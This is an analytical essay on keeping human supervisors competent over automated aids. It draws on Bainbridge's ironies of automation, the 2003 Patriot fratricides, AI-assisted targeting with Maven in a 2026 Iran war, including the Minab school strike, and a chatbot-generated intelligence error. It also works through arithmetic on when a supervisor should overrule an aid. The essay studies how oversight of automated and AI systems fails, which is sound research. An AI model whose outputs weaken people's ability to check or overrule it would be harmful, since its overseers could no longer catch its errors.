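# Keeping human supervisors competent when automated aids outperform them

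## The supervisor's task and the case for training

Machines now do many jobs that people once did by hand, with humans supervising them. An autopilot flies an airliner while the pilots watch the instruments. A computer holds a chemical plant at its target temperature while someone sits in the control room. An air defence system sorts the objects on its radar into friendly and hostile while a crew watches the screen. In each case an automated aid recommends or makes decisions, and a person, the supervisor, monitors the aid and may stop or change what it does. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have written about this job for more than forty years. The same job has since arisen with self-driving cars, and then with AI systems whose work people have to judge.

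The arrangement depends on the supervisor to notice when the aid errs and to overrule it, which means rejecting or reversing its output in that case. But organisations often install an aid because it does the job better than the people supervising it. When a supervisor lets a serious error through, the usual response is more or better training. This approach, training-based oversight, assumes that instruction and practice can enable people to catch the errors of a machine that outperforms them.

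### Manual, in-the-loop and on-the-loop control

Patriot, the U.S. Army's main air and missile defence system, shows the supervisor's job at its most demanding. A Patriot battery consists of a radar, several missile launchers and a control station with a small crew, and the Army has fielded it since 1984. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on the system for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes a continuum of control. Under manual control, people perform most or all of the task. Under in-the-loop control, the machine does part of the work, but people keep selected key functions and make all or most of the decisions. Under on-the-loop control, also called supervisory control, the machine runs the whole operation, while people set its goals, watch its status and step in when they think it necessary. Full autonomy is at the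 far end of the continuum, where nobody can step in.

Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the operator is in the loop. The computer detects and classifies an object, but no missile launches until the operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, the operator is on the loop, and the system fires unless the operator halts it. The crew can also abort a missile already in flight. An operator who hesitates therefore prevents a launch in semi-automatic mode but allows one in automatic mode. Hawley adds that the automatic mode is close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence how the computer reaches an engagement.

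Semi-automatic mode is meant to keep a person in command, but an operator who approves whatever the computer proposes produces the same shots as automatic mode would. Hawley argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in fact fully automated, regardless of what is written in its manual. He is scathing about the American legal requirement of "positive human control" over such weapons. Nobody has clearly defined the requirement, and developers and users have treated little more than a "warm body" at the console as enough to meet it.

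The Army's first guidance told units not to use automatic mode, because the engagement logic, adapted from an older system meant for nuclear war, handled ambiguous objects in crowded skies poorly. Crews switched to automatic during the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to work through each step of an engagement. The Army was pleased with the result. Hawley thinks that this success led to complacency, meaning that people check a reliable aid less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. In 1992 he drafted a paper warning of trouble, but by his account he had no success with it.

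### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge's five-page paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of why this job is hard. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about process control, such as the running of chemical plants and power stations. She reported no experiment of her own and built her argument on other people's studies. The paper came four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Strauch (2017), in a tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, recalls that managers, designers and regulators were then calling for the removal of error-prone operators from such systems.

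Bainbridge replies that a designer who distrusts operators automates everything he can and leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody designed as a job. The two most important are checking that the automatic system is working and taking over, or calling someone who can, when it is not.

Supervisors need manual skill to take over from an automated system. Experienced process operators can move a plant smoothly to a new output level with a few well-timed adjustments, while novices overshoot, correct, and overshoot the other way. Without practice, operators first lose their sense of how much to adjust and when, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Such an operator also cannot tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy adjustment. Supervisors usually have to take over when something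 has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation.

Knowledge of the process fades similarly. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they build up this kind only by acting on it and seeing whether it worked. Bainbridge doubts that classroom theory without practical exercises will stick, or even make sense. She reports a worry that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. The problem also exists in the short term. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who has to intervene suddenly has not had that time.

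Like taking over, keeping watch is hard for a supervisor. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments, going back to Mackworth in 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Rare faults therefore need automatic alarms, but a supervisor with the same limited attention then has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

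All of these are limits of memory, practice and attention, but Bainbridge's most serious irony would trouble even a fresh, alert and well-practised supervisor. The plant uses a computer because it does the job better than a person. It weighs more variables, more quickly and by more exact criteria, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The supervisor can only judge at some higher level whether its decisions look acceptable. Yet if the owners brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate for these decisions, Bainbridge asks, "then which of the decisions is to be accepted?" She concludes that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

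Her verdict applies only where human judgement is inadequate to the decision and the supervisor cannot follow the computer's working. To remove the second condition, she says, the computer would have to decide by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even where that is not technically the most efficient way. Designers can therefore regain some oversight by giving up some performance.

Bainbridge is somewhat more hopeful about training than the word "impossible" suggests. She proposes that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or, if managers find that laughable, practise on simulators. A crude simulator can teach how a plant generally behaves, but operators need an expensive one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. To prepare operators for such faults, training can only teach general strategies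 and provide practice on faults that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not. She opposes making the real computer fail more often to keep operators awake, because they would then stop trusting it. This is an early objection to fault insertion, the practice of placing known errors among an aid's outputs to train or test its supervisor.

The last irony in her discussion of training is that the most successful automated systems "may need the greatest investment in human operator training". Operators get regular practice from the frequent alarms of an unreliable system, but almost none from a very reliable one. Yet a manager looking at the reliable system's fault record would see the least reason to pay for training.

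Strauch, who had retired from the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board, counted about 1,800 scholarly works that had cited the paper by November 2016, and judged that the problems it described were still unresolved. Two cases involving the Patriot missile system in the spring of 2003 are better evidence for the paper's argument than the number of citations.

### The Tornado and the F-18

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, two Royal Air Force Tornado jets were flying back to their base in Kuwait while a Patriot crew on the ground watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes what happened next. As the second Tornado began its descent, at just under 18,000 feet, Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters.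 The crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming directly at them. They sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

The computer's criteria for a hostile missile were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending to land fitted them. The absence of an IFF reply was one of those criteria, so when the crew checked for a reply and heard nothing, they were mostly counting the same evidence twice. The missing reply was also poor evidence because the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure of a kind that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but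 nobody had loaded it.

The crew lacked independent grounds, meaning evidence from outside the aid about whether it was wrong in this case. Such evidence existed, since other units had a wider picture of the air traffic. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The RAF board of inquiry thought that with a better picture the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. It also thought that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, since Patriot would have reclassified it when its path changed.

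The Ministry says the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its soldiers, puts the time at less than ten seconds. Neither account explains the other's figure. The difference matters because the crew may have had time to ask a question over the radio in a minute, but not in ten seconds.

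The second shootdown happened despite a precaution adopted after the first. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars*, commanders had their batteries put the launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready, which gave people a chance to check its decision. Then electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battle at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that the batteries should prepare. But they were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor was a new type that uses its own seeker to steer into a target. It flew towards the false track until its seeker picked up a U.S. Navy F-18, then struck the aircraft and killed the pilot.

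Investigators reached different conclusions about the people involved. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had given the order, because it found that he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that a military investigation attributed the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries. In the Tornado case, U.S. Central Command concluded that the Patriot crew had fired within existing procedures and rules of engagement (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

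The two cases differ more than their usual pairing suggests. In the Tornado case, people decided to fire, relying on the computer's classification because they had almost no other evidence to weigh against it. In the F-18 case, probably nobody knew he was deciding to fire. The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. A better judge of radar tracks might have helped in the Tornado case, but the F-18 case first required someone who had the machine's settings clearly in mind.

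### Two shots out of how many?

Hawley's 2007 report counts 11 engagements in total by American units in 2003, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Fratricide, the military word for killing one's own side, therefore accounted for 18% of engagements, a rate he repeats in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). His *Patriot Wars* wrongly describes all 11 as ballistic missile engagements. The computer mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, so even that error did not make it a ballistic missile engagement.

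Against real missiles the system did very well. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) claims nine interceptions out of nine. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the Secretary of Defense, was a little more cautious and counted eight successes and one probable success. (It also lists three fratricide incidents where Hawley lists two. The third was an American aircraft firing on a Patriot battery, so it tells us nothing about Patriot's judgement.)

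The aid was inaccurate per shot but extremely accurate per object observed. Nearly one in five shots was fired at a friendly aircraft, though that percentage is uncertain because it rests on only two cases. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties and there were about 60 Patriot fire units in the field, so the Board estimated that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many observations, even a very small chance of error will produce a disaster. A crew member could have watched the screen for weeks, found every classification correct, and learned to trust the system shortly before it made an error.

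### What the Army prescribed

In 2004 Michael Vane, the general in charge of Army air defence, complained to Hawley's laboratory that operators lacked vigilance and trusted the automation absolutely, and asked how this had happened. Hawley's team agreed with the description but put much of the blame higher in the chain of command. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified objects, but operator training never covered this. The prevailing culture was to react quickly and trust the system. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people into key positions. An Army board of inquiry called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

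Hawley calls the outcome automation bias, which he defines as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. A stricter definition is following an aid even though other available evidence shows it is wrong. That definition does not fit the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado very well, because so little other evidence had reached them. It fits the Army better, because the Army had the test results.

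There were also signs of lost skill. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that, according to an Army briefing, Patriot's tactical control officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for twelve years and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft "have atrophied". The Army attributed this to the choice of what to train, not to the computer, so the briefing only partly supports Bainbridge.

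The remedy was to give operators more control and to make their judgement worth consulting. The Defense Science Board also recommended more operator control, and the Army later added a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent before the system engages a track. In the 2011 article, Hawley insists that operators need expertise, which he distinguishes from ordinary training. He means the ability to think critically about an unfolding situation. He says this takes practice on hard cases and coaching by experts, and that even a journeyman's level takes several years of full-time work. The Board wanted exercises with confusing scenarios and surprises that crews had not been briefed on. Both recommendations imply that crews should learn how the machine fails and practise doubting it.

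By 2017 the Army had done part of this. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army now accepted that the system is not always right. It had also added further oversight to engagement decisions and included incidents like those of 2003 in training. Instructors taught trainees to check the system's classifications by querying it. This is better than trusting the system without question, but the answers presumably still come from Patriot's own radar and computer, so they are only partly independent evidence.

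Much else stayed the same. Training had not become substantially longer, and routine personnel moves still took people out of the job before they were good at it. A trial of more demanding practice had gone well, but the Army did little to follow it up. Hawley reports that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script and crews faced situations they had not trained for.

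The Army never gave its crews the years of practice that Hawley asked for, so it is too early to conclude from this that training fails. But the record shows how hard such training is to get. Three airmen had died, a general had asked for answers and several official inquiries had pointed to training, yet some thirteen years later the programme was still mostly additions to an old curriculum. The quickest fix of 2003 did not rely on the crews' judgement. After the F-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred the crews from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot, and Patriot launched nothing more in that campaign.

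Hawley has argued for better training longer than anyone, but he now doubts both the Army's follow-through and whether any amount of training is enough. He writes that he is "no longer sure" what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise a nearly autonomous system. The job requires sustained vigilance and a constantly updated grasp of the whole situation, and people are very poor at both. In many respects, he says, it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He still thinks automation is necessary against a mass missile attack, and he lists a high level of user expertise among the conditions for using it prudently.

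### The argument against relying on training

From Bainbridge's paper and the Patriot record one can assemble an argument stronger than either of them makes outright:

1. The aid is more accurate than its supervisor, and it is opaque, in the sense that the supervisor cannot follow in the time available how it reached its output.
2. The supervisor therefore lacks independent grounds for overruling it in a particular case.
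3. Overruling becomes rare.
4. Without practice and feedback, the competence that overruling requires fades.
5. Training cannot restore that competence.

If all five hold, the supervisor still has the authority to overrule but can no longer use it well. Oversight is then a formality, and an organisation that responds to each accident with another training course keeps it that way.

The claims that supervisors rarely overrule the aid and that their competence fades are about how people behave, so experiments can test them. They also reinforce the argument, because a supervisor who has lost the skill has even less basis for overruling the aid next time. The argument depends most on its claim about training, since Bainbridge and Hawley accept much of what comes before it and still prescribe practice. The "therefore" in the second step is open to question, because an aid can be more accurate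 overall while its supervisor has access to a fact it lacks. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no such fact, but battalion headquarters might have, and the radio equipment needed to reach it was still in transit.

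## What it means for an aid to be more accurate and opaque

The argument against relying on training starts from an aid that is more accurate than its supervisor and that the supervisor cannot understand. Each condition can mean several things, which is easy to overlook if we accept both on a general impression that the machine is better and nobody understands it. Whether the supervisor has any basis for judging the aid's output depends on which meanings apply.

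### Five senses of "outperforms"

In the plainest sense, an aid is more accurate than its supervisor if it gets more answers right across all the cases they might judge. An aid may instead be more accurate on one class of cases, such as ballistic missiles, and less accurate on another, such as aircraft. It may be faster or get through more work without being more accurate. It may make fewer catastrophic errors, whatever its total number of errors. Or it may better serve people's actual goal, which is different from accuracy because an aid can correctly answer the wrong question.

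An aid can easily be more accurate than a human supervisor on average but less accurate on the cases that matter most. Suppose, using invented figures, that an aid and a supervisor each judge the same 10,000 objects, of which 100 belong to a rare and difficult class.

| | Common cases (9,900) | Rare cases (100) | All cases (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid: correct | 9,801 (99%) | 40 (40%) | 9,841 (98.4%) |
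| Supervisor: correct | 9,405 (95%) | 80 (80%) | 9,485 (94.9%) |

The aid makes 159 errors and the supervisor makes 515, so if all errors are equally harmful, the aid performs much better. But on the rare cases the aid makes 60 errors to the supervisor's 20. Once a rare error is about ten times as harmful as a common one, the supervisor does less harm overall. In air defence the ratio could be far higher than ten, since some errors waste an interceptor and others kill everyone aboard an aircraft. If the testers had used only common cases, the aid would have scored 99% and they would have missed its weakness on rare ones.

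Another reason to count catastrophic errors separately is that a program used by a hundred analysts can repeat one mistake a hundred times, whereas analysts working separately will make different mistakes. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, quotes a similar warning from Steven Feldstein, a former U.S. deputy assistant secretary of state, that when software does most of the work of turning intelligence into targets, a design flaw can easily have outsized effects. An aid that makes fewer errors than its supervisors could therefore still do more harm in a single day than they ever would.

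The gap between the question an aid answers and its owners' goal is clearest in the choice of military targets. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes British targeting doctrine, in which a legal adviser answers whether forces could strike a target lawfully and a policy adviser answers whether they should. A lawful strike may still alienate a government whose support the eventual peace depends on. Feldstein thinks American leaders in the 2026 war with Iran confused the pace of strikes with progress towards victory. By July, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, the U.S. commander had told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. The war was still going on in late November. This shows how far an aid can succeed by its own measure without delivering what people wanted from it, though it doesn't prove that slower targeting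 would have won the war.

### Patriot's borrowed logic

The Patriot air defence system is a real case of an aid that excels at one class and does badly at another. Hawley asked an engineer at the prime contractor where the rules for Patriot's automatic mode had come from. The engineer said the company had adapted them from Safeguard, the first operational American system for shooting down ballistic missiles. The Army deployed Safeguard briefly in the 1970s, before the United States gave it up under a treaty with the Soviet Union. This is a secondhand account from one engineer, but it would explain much of Patriot's uneven performance.

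Safeguard was designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once a person authorized it, the computer ran the battle mostly on its own. Hawley considers this a reasonable design for that job. In a nuclear war, people will accept a high risk of a mistaken shot because a warhead that gets through is so much worse. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and objects are more ambiguous, and usually in wars where a mistaken shot is a disaster. Hawley calls its logic "brittle" there, meaning it cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. By his account, Patriot had an automatic mode partly because the mode was available from Safeguard and partly because some Cold War situations might have called for it.

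Whether Patriot outperforms its crew depends on the threat. No human crew can match it against a large salvo of ballistic missiles. Hawley also warns that operators may trust the system too little during a mass attack, hold it back and become overwhelmed. The computer's advantage is much less obvious when the target is an ambiguous aircraft at 18,000 feet.

The crew cannot simply trust the computer about missiles and doubt it about aircraft, because the crew relies on the computer to identify which objects are missiles. In both fratricides of 2003, the mistake was to report a missile where there was none. Knowing an aid's average accuracy on each class will not help a supervisor much if the aid is the only source of information about which class the present case belongs to.

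### Four kinds of opacity

People call an aid opaque for at least four reasons. Its makers may keep the design secret. The process may be too complex for anyone to follow, even with access to the full design. It may be simple enough to follow on paper but run too fast to follow live. Or the process may be clear, but people can't see the data that went into it.

Patriot in 2003 was opaque mainly because of its speed. People had written its criteria, and investigators could work through them afterwards, but the crew didn't have time to. A modern language model is opaque because of its complexity. It produces text by calculating with billions of learned numbers, and its developers can inspect every number and still be unable to say why the model produced a particular sentence.

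The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition of epistemic opacity in his 2009 paper *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods*. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether to believe the result. He calls it essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. He was writing about computer simulations, in which no scientist could check every step of the calculation.

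Humphreys defines opacity relative to a person and a time. Patriot's logic was opaque to the crew during the engagement and much less so to an engineer the following month. A security clearance can give a person access to secret information, and a label giving the source and date can show that data are stale. More time can remove opacity caused by speed, if the decision can be delayed. Only complexity seems a possible source of essential opacity, and even then a person may be able to understand part of the process.

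His definition is also very demanding. Hardly anyone knows all the relevant elements of a pocket calculator. A supervisor needs to know only the element that would reveal the error in the case at hand, which might be somewhere among a billion calculations or might be the date on a photograph.

### Trusting what one cannot follow

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek gave a reply to worries about opacity in their 2018 paper *Grounds for Trust*. They accept that many computer simulations are essentially opaque and deny that this makes it unreasonable to believe the results. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, a person can justifiably believe the output of a process that reliably gives correct results, without seeing how it does so. They list four sources of evidence for reliability:

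- verification and validation, which means checking that the program calculates correctly and that its results match the world;
- robustness analysis, which means seeing whether the results survive changes in the assumptions;
- the history of earlier successes and failures;
- the knowledge of experts in the field.

This seems right, if incomplete. A nurse can trust a thermometer without knowing how its sensor works, and it would be strange to hold a computer to a higher standard just because it is a computer. This view also offers an answer to Bainbridge's question about which of the computer's decisions a monitor should accept. The monitor can accept them all if the computer's record is good enough.

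Two difficulties remain. First, a process is reliable only over some range of cases. Even if Safeguard's logic had passed every test against warheads in space, that record would not have justified trusting it to do Patriot's job, because the two jobs differed in ways that mattered. Second, a supervisor's job is to find the exceptions. A record of 99% correct outputs gives the supervisor an excellent reason to accept each output but doesn't help identify the 1% to reject. Durán and Formanek explain how a user can be justified in deferring to an opaque aid, but a supervisor who defers every time, however reasonably, adds nothing to the aid.

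Their defence also requires that somebody has good evidence of the aid's reliability. That evidence is hard to find for the best-known military aid of 2026.

### Maven and the school at Minab

U.S. forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System to plan strikes in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The system combines more than 150 data inputs and is used between the first intelligence and the later stages of human review, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Military staff had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but with Maven much of that work took minutes. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives a White House count of more than 13,000 targets hit by U.S. forces in the first 38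 days.

Outsiders disagree about what parts of the system do. Summers describes Maven as running Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, and helping to generate and rank targets. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says instead that the language model scans and summarises documents, and that such models are a long way from being able to make targeting decisions. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) also disputes a published description of Claude's role. This opacity comes from secrecy and affects the public most. The officers using Maven presumably know more, though some seem to have misunderstood what it would do for them.

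On the first day of the war, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Published death tolls range from 156 to more than 170, and most of the dead were children. The school was once inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites satellite analysis by Amnesty International showing that a wall separated the school from the compound by 2016. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*, published by Common Dreams, reports that a U.N. mission concluded the school was the intended point of impact.

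What happened inside the targeting process is less certain, because the account comes from unnamed officials who described an internal Pentagon investigation to the press. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The description of the site is also in dispute, since Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads U.S. Central Command, told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base.

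According to the officials' account in the Los Angeles Times, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019, years before the war, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Maven received the old classification and recommended the site as a target for the first day. Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information, though it is not clear why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence of an error by its software.

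This evidence does not show that an AI chose the school. Gupta's *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (2026) relays a former senior defence official's warning, made to the Washington Post, against assuming that Maven had nominated the site, since it had probably been on American target lists for years. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* likewise finds nothing in the reporting to show that an AI system made the decision independently. The accounts are consistent with each other if people put the site on a list, Maven gave it priority, and people approved it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that such systems can amplify existing intelligence failures without having created them.

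If the officials are right, the opacity that mattered at Minab was in the data. A reviewer could have caught the error with a recent photograph, the note from 2019 or an internet search, without following a difficult calculation. According to Albergotti, Reuters found the school by scanning Iranian business listings. The organisation could therefore have found independent grounds for overruling the recommendation, even if they were not on the screen of the person approving the strike.

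The Pentagon also had civilian harm mitigation teams to look for this sort of mistake. These teams map the civilians around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to strike it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut several of them by about 90%, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. No one on that team reviewed the Minab site, though officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake. Much as with the Tornado, the problem was less that a human could not match the machine than that a fact never reached the person who needed it.

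Since the strike, Palantir has added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these had already caught some anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has also tightened its targeting procedures and is using AI more to verify intelligence. 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, a third-hand Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, mentions dozens of adjustments to Maven and new public sources of data on where civilians are. It also says that some officials and experts privately think the chance of a repeat is still high.

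These changes address the right kind of opacity because they show the age and quality of the data. But the staff who wrongly expected Maven to flag stale records in February now have some reason to expect it, and they may check less as a result. Whether the changes help overall depends on how many stale records the new functions miss, and nobody has published that figure.

### The cargo of a Chinese ship

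In a second case from the same war, a report nearly led U.S. forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. CNN broke the story on 18 September 2026, citing four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment, so this account is less certain than the basic facts about Minab.

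Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that in the spring an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated it. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* cites two sources who said that armed personnel were preparing to board.

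CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. It is also unclear how the officials found the error, but they did find it and called off the operation, so oversight worked, though alarmingly late.

The chatbot's reasoning may well have been too complex to follow, but the second use of AI probably did more harm to oversight. The report looked ordinary, so its readers had no reason to ask where the conclusion came from. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She said AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from. Stating at the top of the report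 that a chatbot had identified the cargo would have taken almost no effort and removed most of this opacity.

### Faster than analysts, but more accurate?

There is good evidence that Maven is fast, but almost no public evidence that it is more accurate than the analysts it assists. In the one direct comparison available, it was less accurate. Bloomberg reported Pentagon data in 2024, which Air Force Times repeats, that put Maven's accuracy at about 60% and the analysts' at 84%. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures are at least two years old and the software has changed a great deal since, so they are a poor guide to how it performs now. But a claim that Maven is now more accurate than analysts would need newer figures, and none have appeared.

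Results in the field do not fill the gap. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. Harm rose after Maven was introduced, but that alone can't show that the software was to blame, because the number and kind of strikes may have changed at the same time. In the Iran campaign, one of more than 13,000 targets is known to have been a school, but nobody outside the Pentagon knows how many of the others were also mistakes, or how many mistakes analysts working by hand would have made on the same list. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries cannot say whether their tools are making things better or worse if they do not assess the effects of operations involving AI.

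Albergotti makes the best case on the other side. He argues that an AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake at Minab, because software can compare old and new satellite images and search public records far more widely than people can. This is plausible, and the anomalies caught by Maven's new functions support it a little. But he is describing what a suitable aid could do if somebody assigned it the task, and as far as the reporting shows, nobody had done that in February.

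For Maven, then, the first premise of the argument holds for speed and volume but is unproven for accuracy. A reviewer with a thousand targets and a day to clear them will approve nearly all of them, whether or not the software is accurate. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses before Congress in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of such decisions. Greater accuracy would give the reviewer a reason to defer to the software, but speed alone does not. With another hour and a current photograph, the reviewer might have judged the target better.

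## When a less accurate supervisor should overrule the aid

According to the argument against relying on training, a supervisor who disagrees with a more accurate aid has no independent grounds for overruling it. Simple arithmetic shows that this is correct if the supervisor knows only that they disagree, but it may be wrong if the supervisor knows one more fact about the case or if one kind of error is much worse than the other.

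### Who is right when they disagree?

Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether an object on the radar is hostile. Let a be the aid's accuracy and h the human supervisor's. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other any more likely. They disagree only when exactly one of them is right. The aid alone is right with probability a(1 − h), and the supervisor alone with probability h(1 − a). When they disagree, the chance that the aid is right is therefore

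a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

The table applies this to a supervisor who is right 85% of the time and judges 10,000 cases alongside aids of different accuracy.

| Aid's accuracy | Disagreements | Aid right | Supervisor right | Chance that the aid is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,200 | 1,350 | 850 | 61% |
| 95% | 1,850 | 1,425 | 425 | 77% |
| 99% | 1,570 | 1,485 | 85 | 95% |

A supervisor working with the 90% aid is right in almost two out of five disagreements, which is a decent reason to look again. With the 99% aid, the supervisor is right in only about one in eighteen. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the supervisor should let the aid's answer stand for every aid in the table. Overruling the 95% aid in a random half of disagreements lowers the accuracy of the final decisions from 95% to 90%.

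Real errors are rarely independent. A blurred photograph misleads people and software alike, and both may rely on the same outdated database. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give a formula that allows for this. If the error rates are e₁ and e₂ and the correlation between the errors is ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

e₁e₂ + ρ√[e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)]

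*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) provides a realistic value of ρ. People and AI models judged the same 3,957 items, on tasks such as spotting deceptive answers and unsafe plans, and their errors had a correlation of 0.41. If the errors of the 85% supervisor and the 95% aid were that closely correlated, the supervisor would be right and the aid wrong in about 106 of the 10,000 cases, down from 425 with independent errors. The aid would be right in 91% of disagreements, up from 77%.

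Whatever the correlation between their errors, the aid is right in 1,000 more of these disagreements than the supervisor, because that is the difference between their accuracies over 10,000 cases. Even a supervisor who was right about all 500 of the aid's errors would be wrong about 1,500 other cases, so the aid would still be right in three disagreements out of four. In a yes-or-no decision, therefore, disagreement alone never makes the less accurate party more likely to be right. The correlation determines how many of the aid's errors the supervisor could catch.

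That number can be large. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, committees of three paid raters were right on 62.5% of the items and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. The committees were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse happened on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%. (The researchers had picked tasks that a screening model found hard, so the near tie between people and machine is partly of their own making.)

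In practice, nobody always knew which answer to believe. The researchers used various measures of confidence to choose between the two answers, in 260 combinations of dataset, measure and pairing. Even the best rule for each combination did 0.3 percentage points worse, on average, than the better source alone. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports similarly disappointing results in forecasting. In its theory, too, the gain from combining a person and a model depends on how their errors correlate, and current models did not meet the theory's conditions. Prompting the models to make different mistakes from people helped little.

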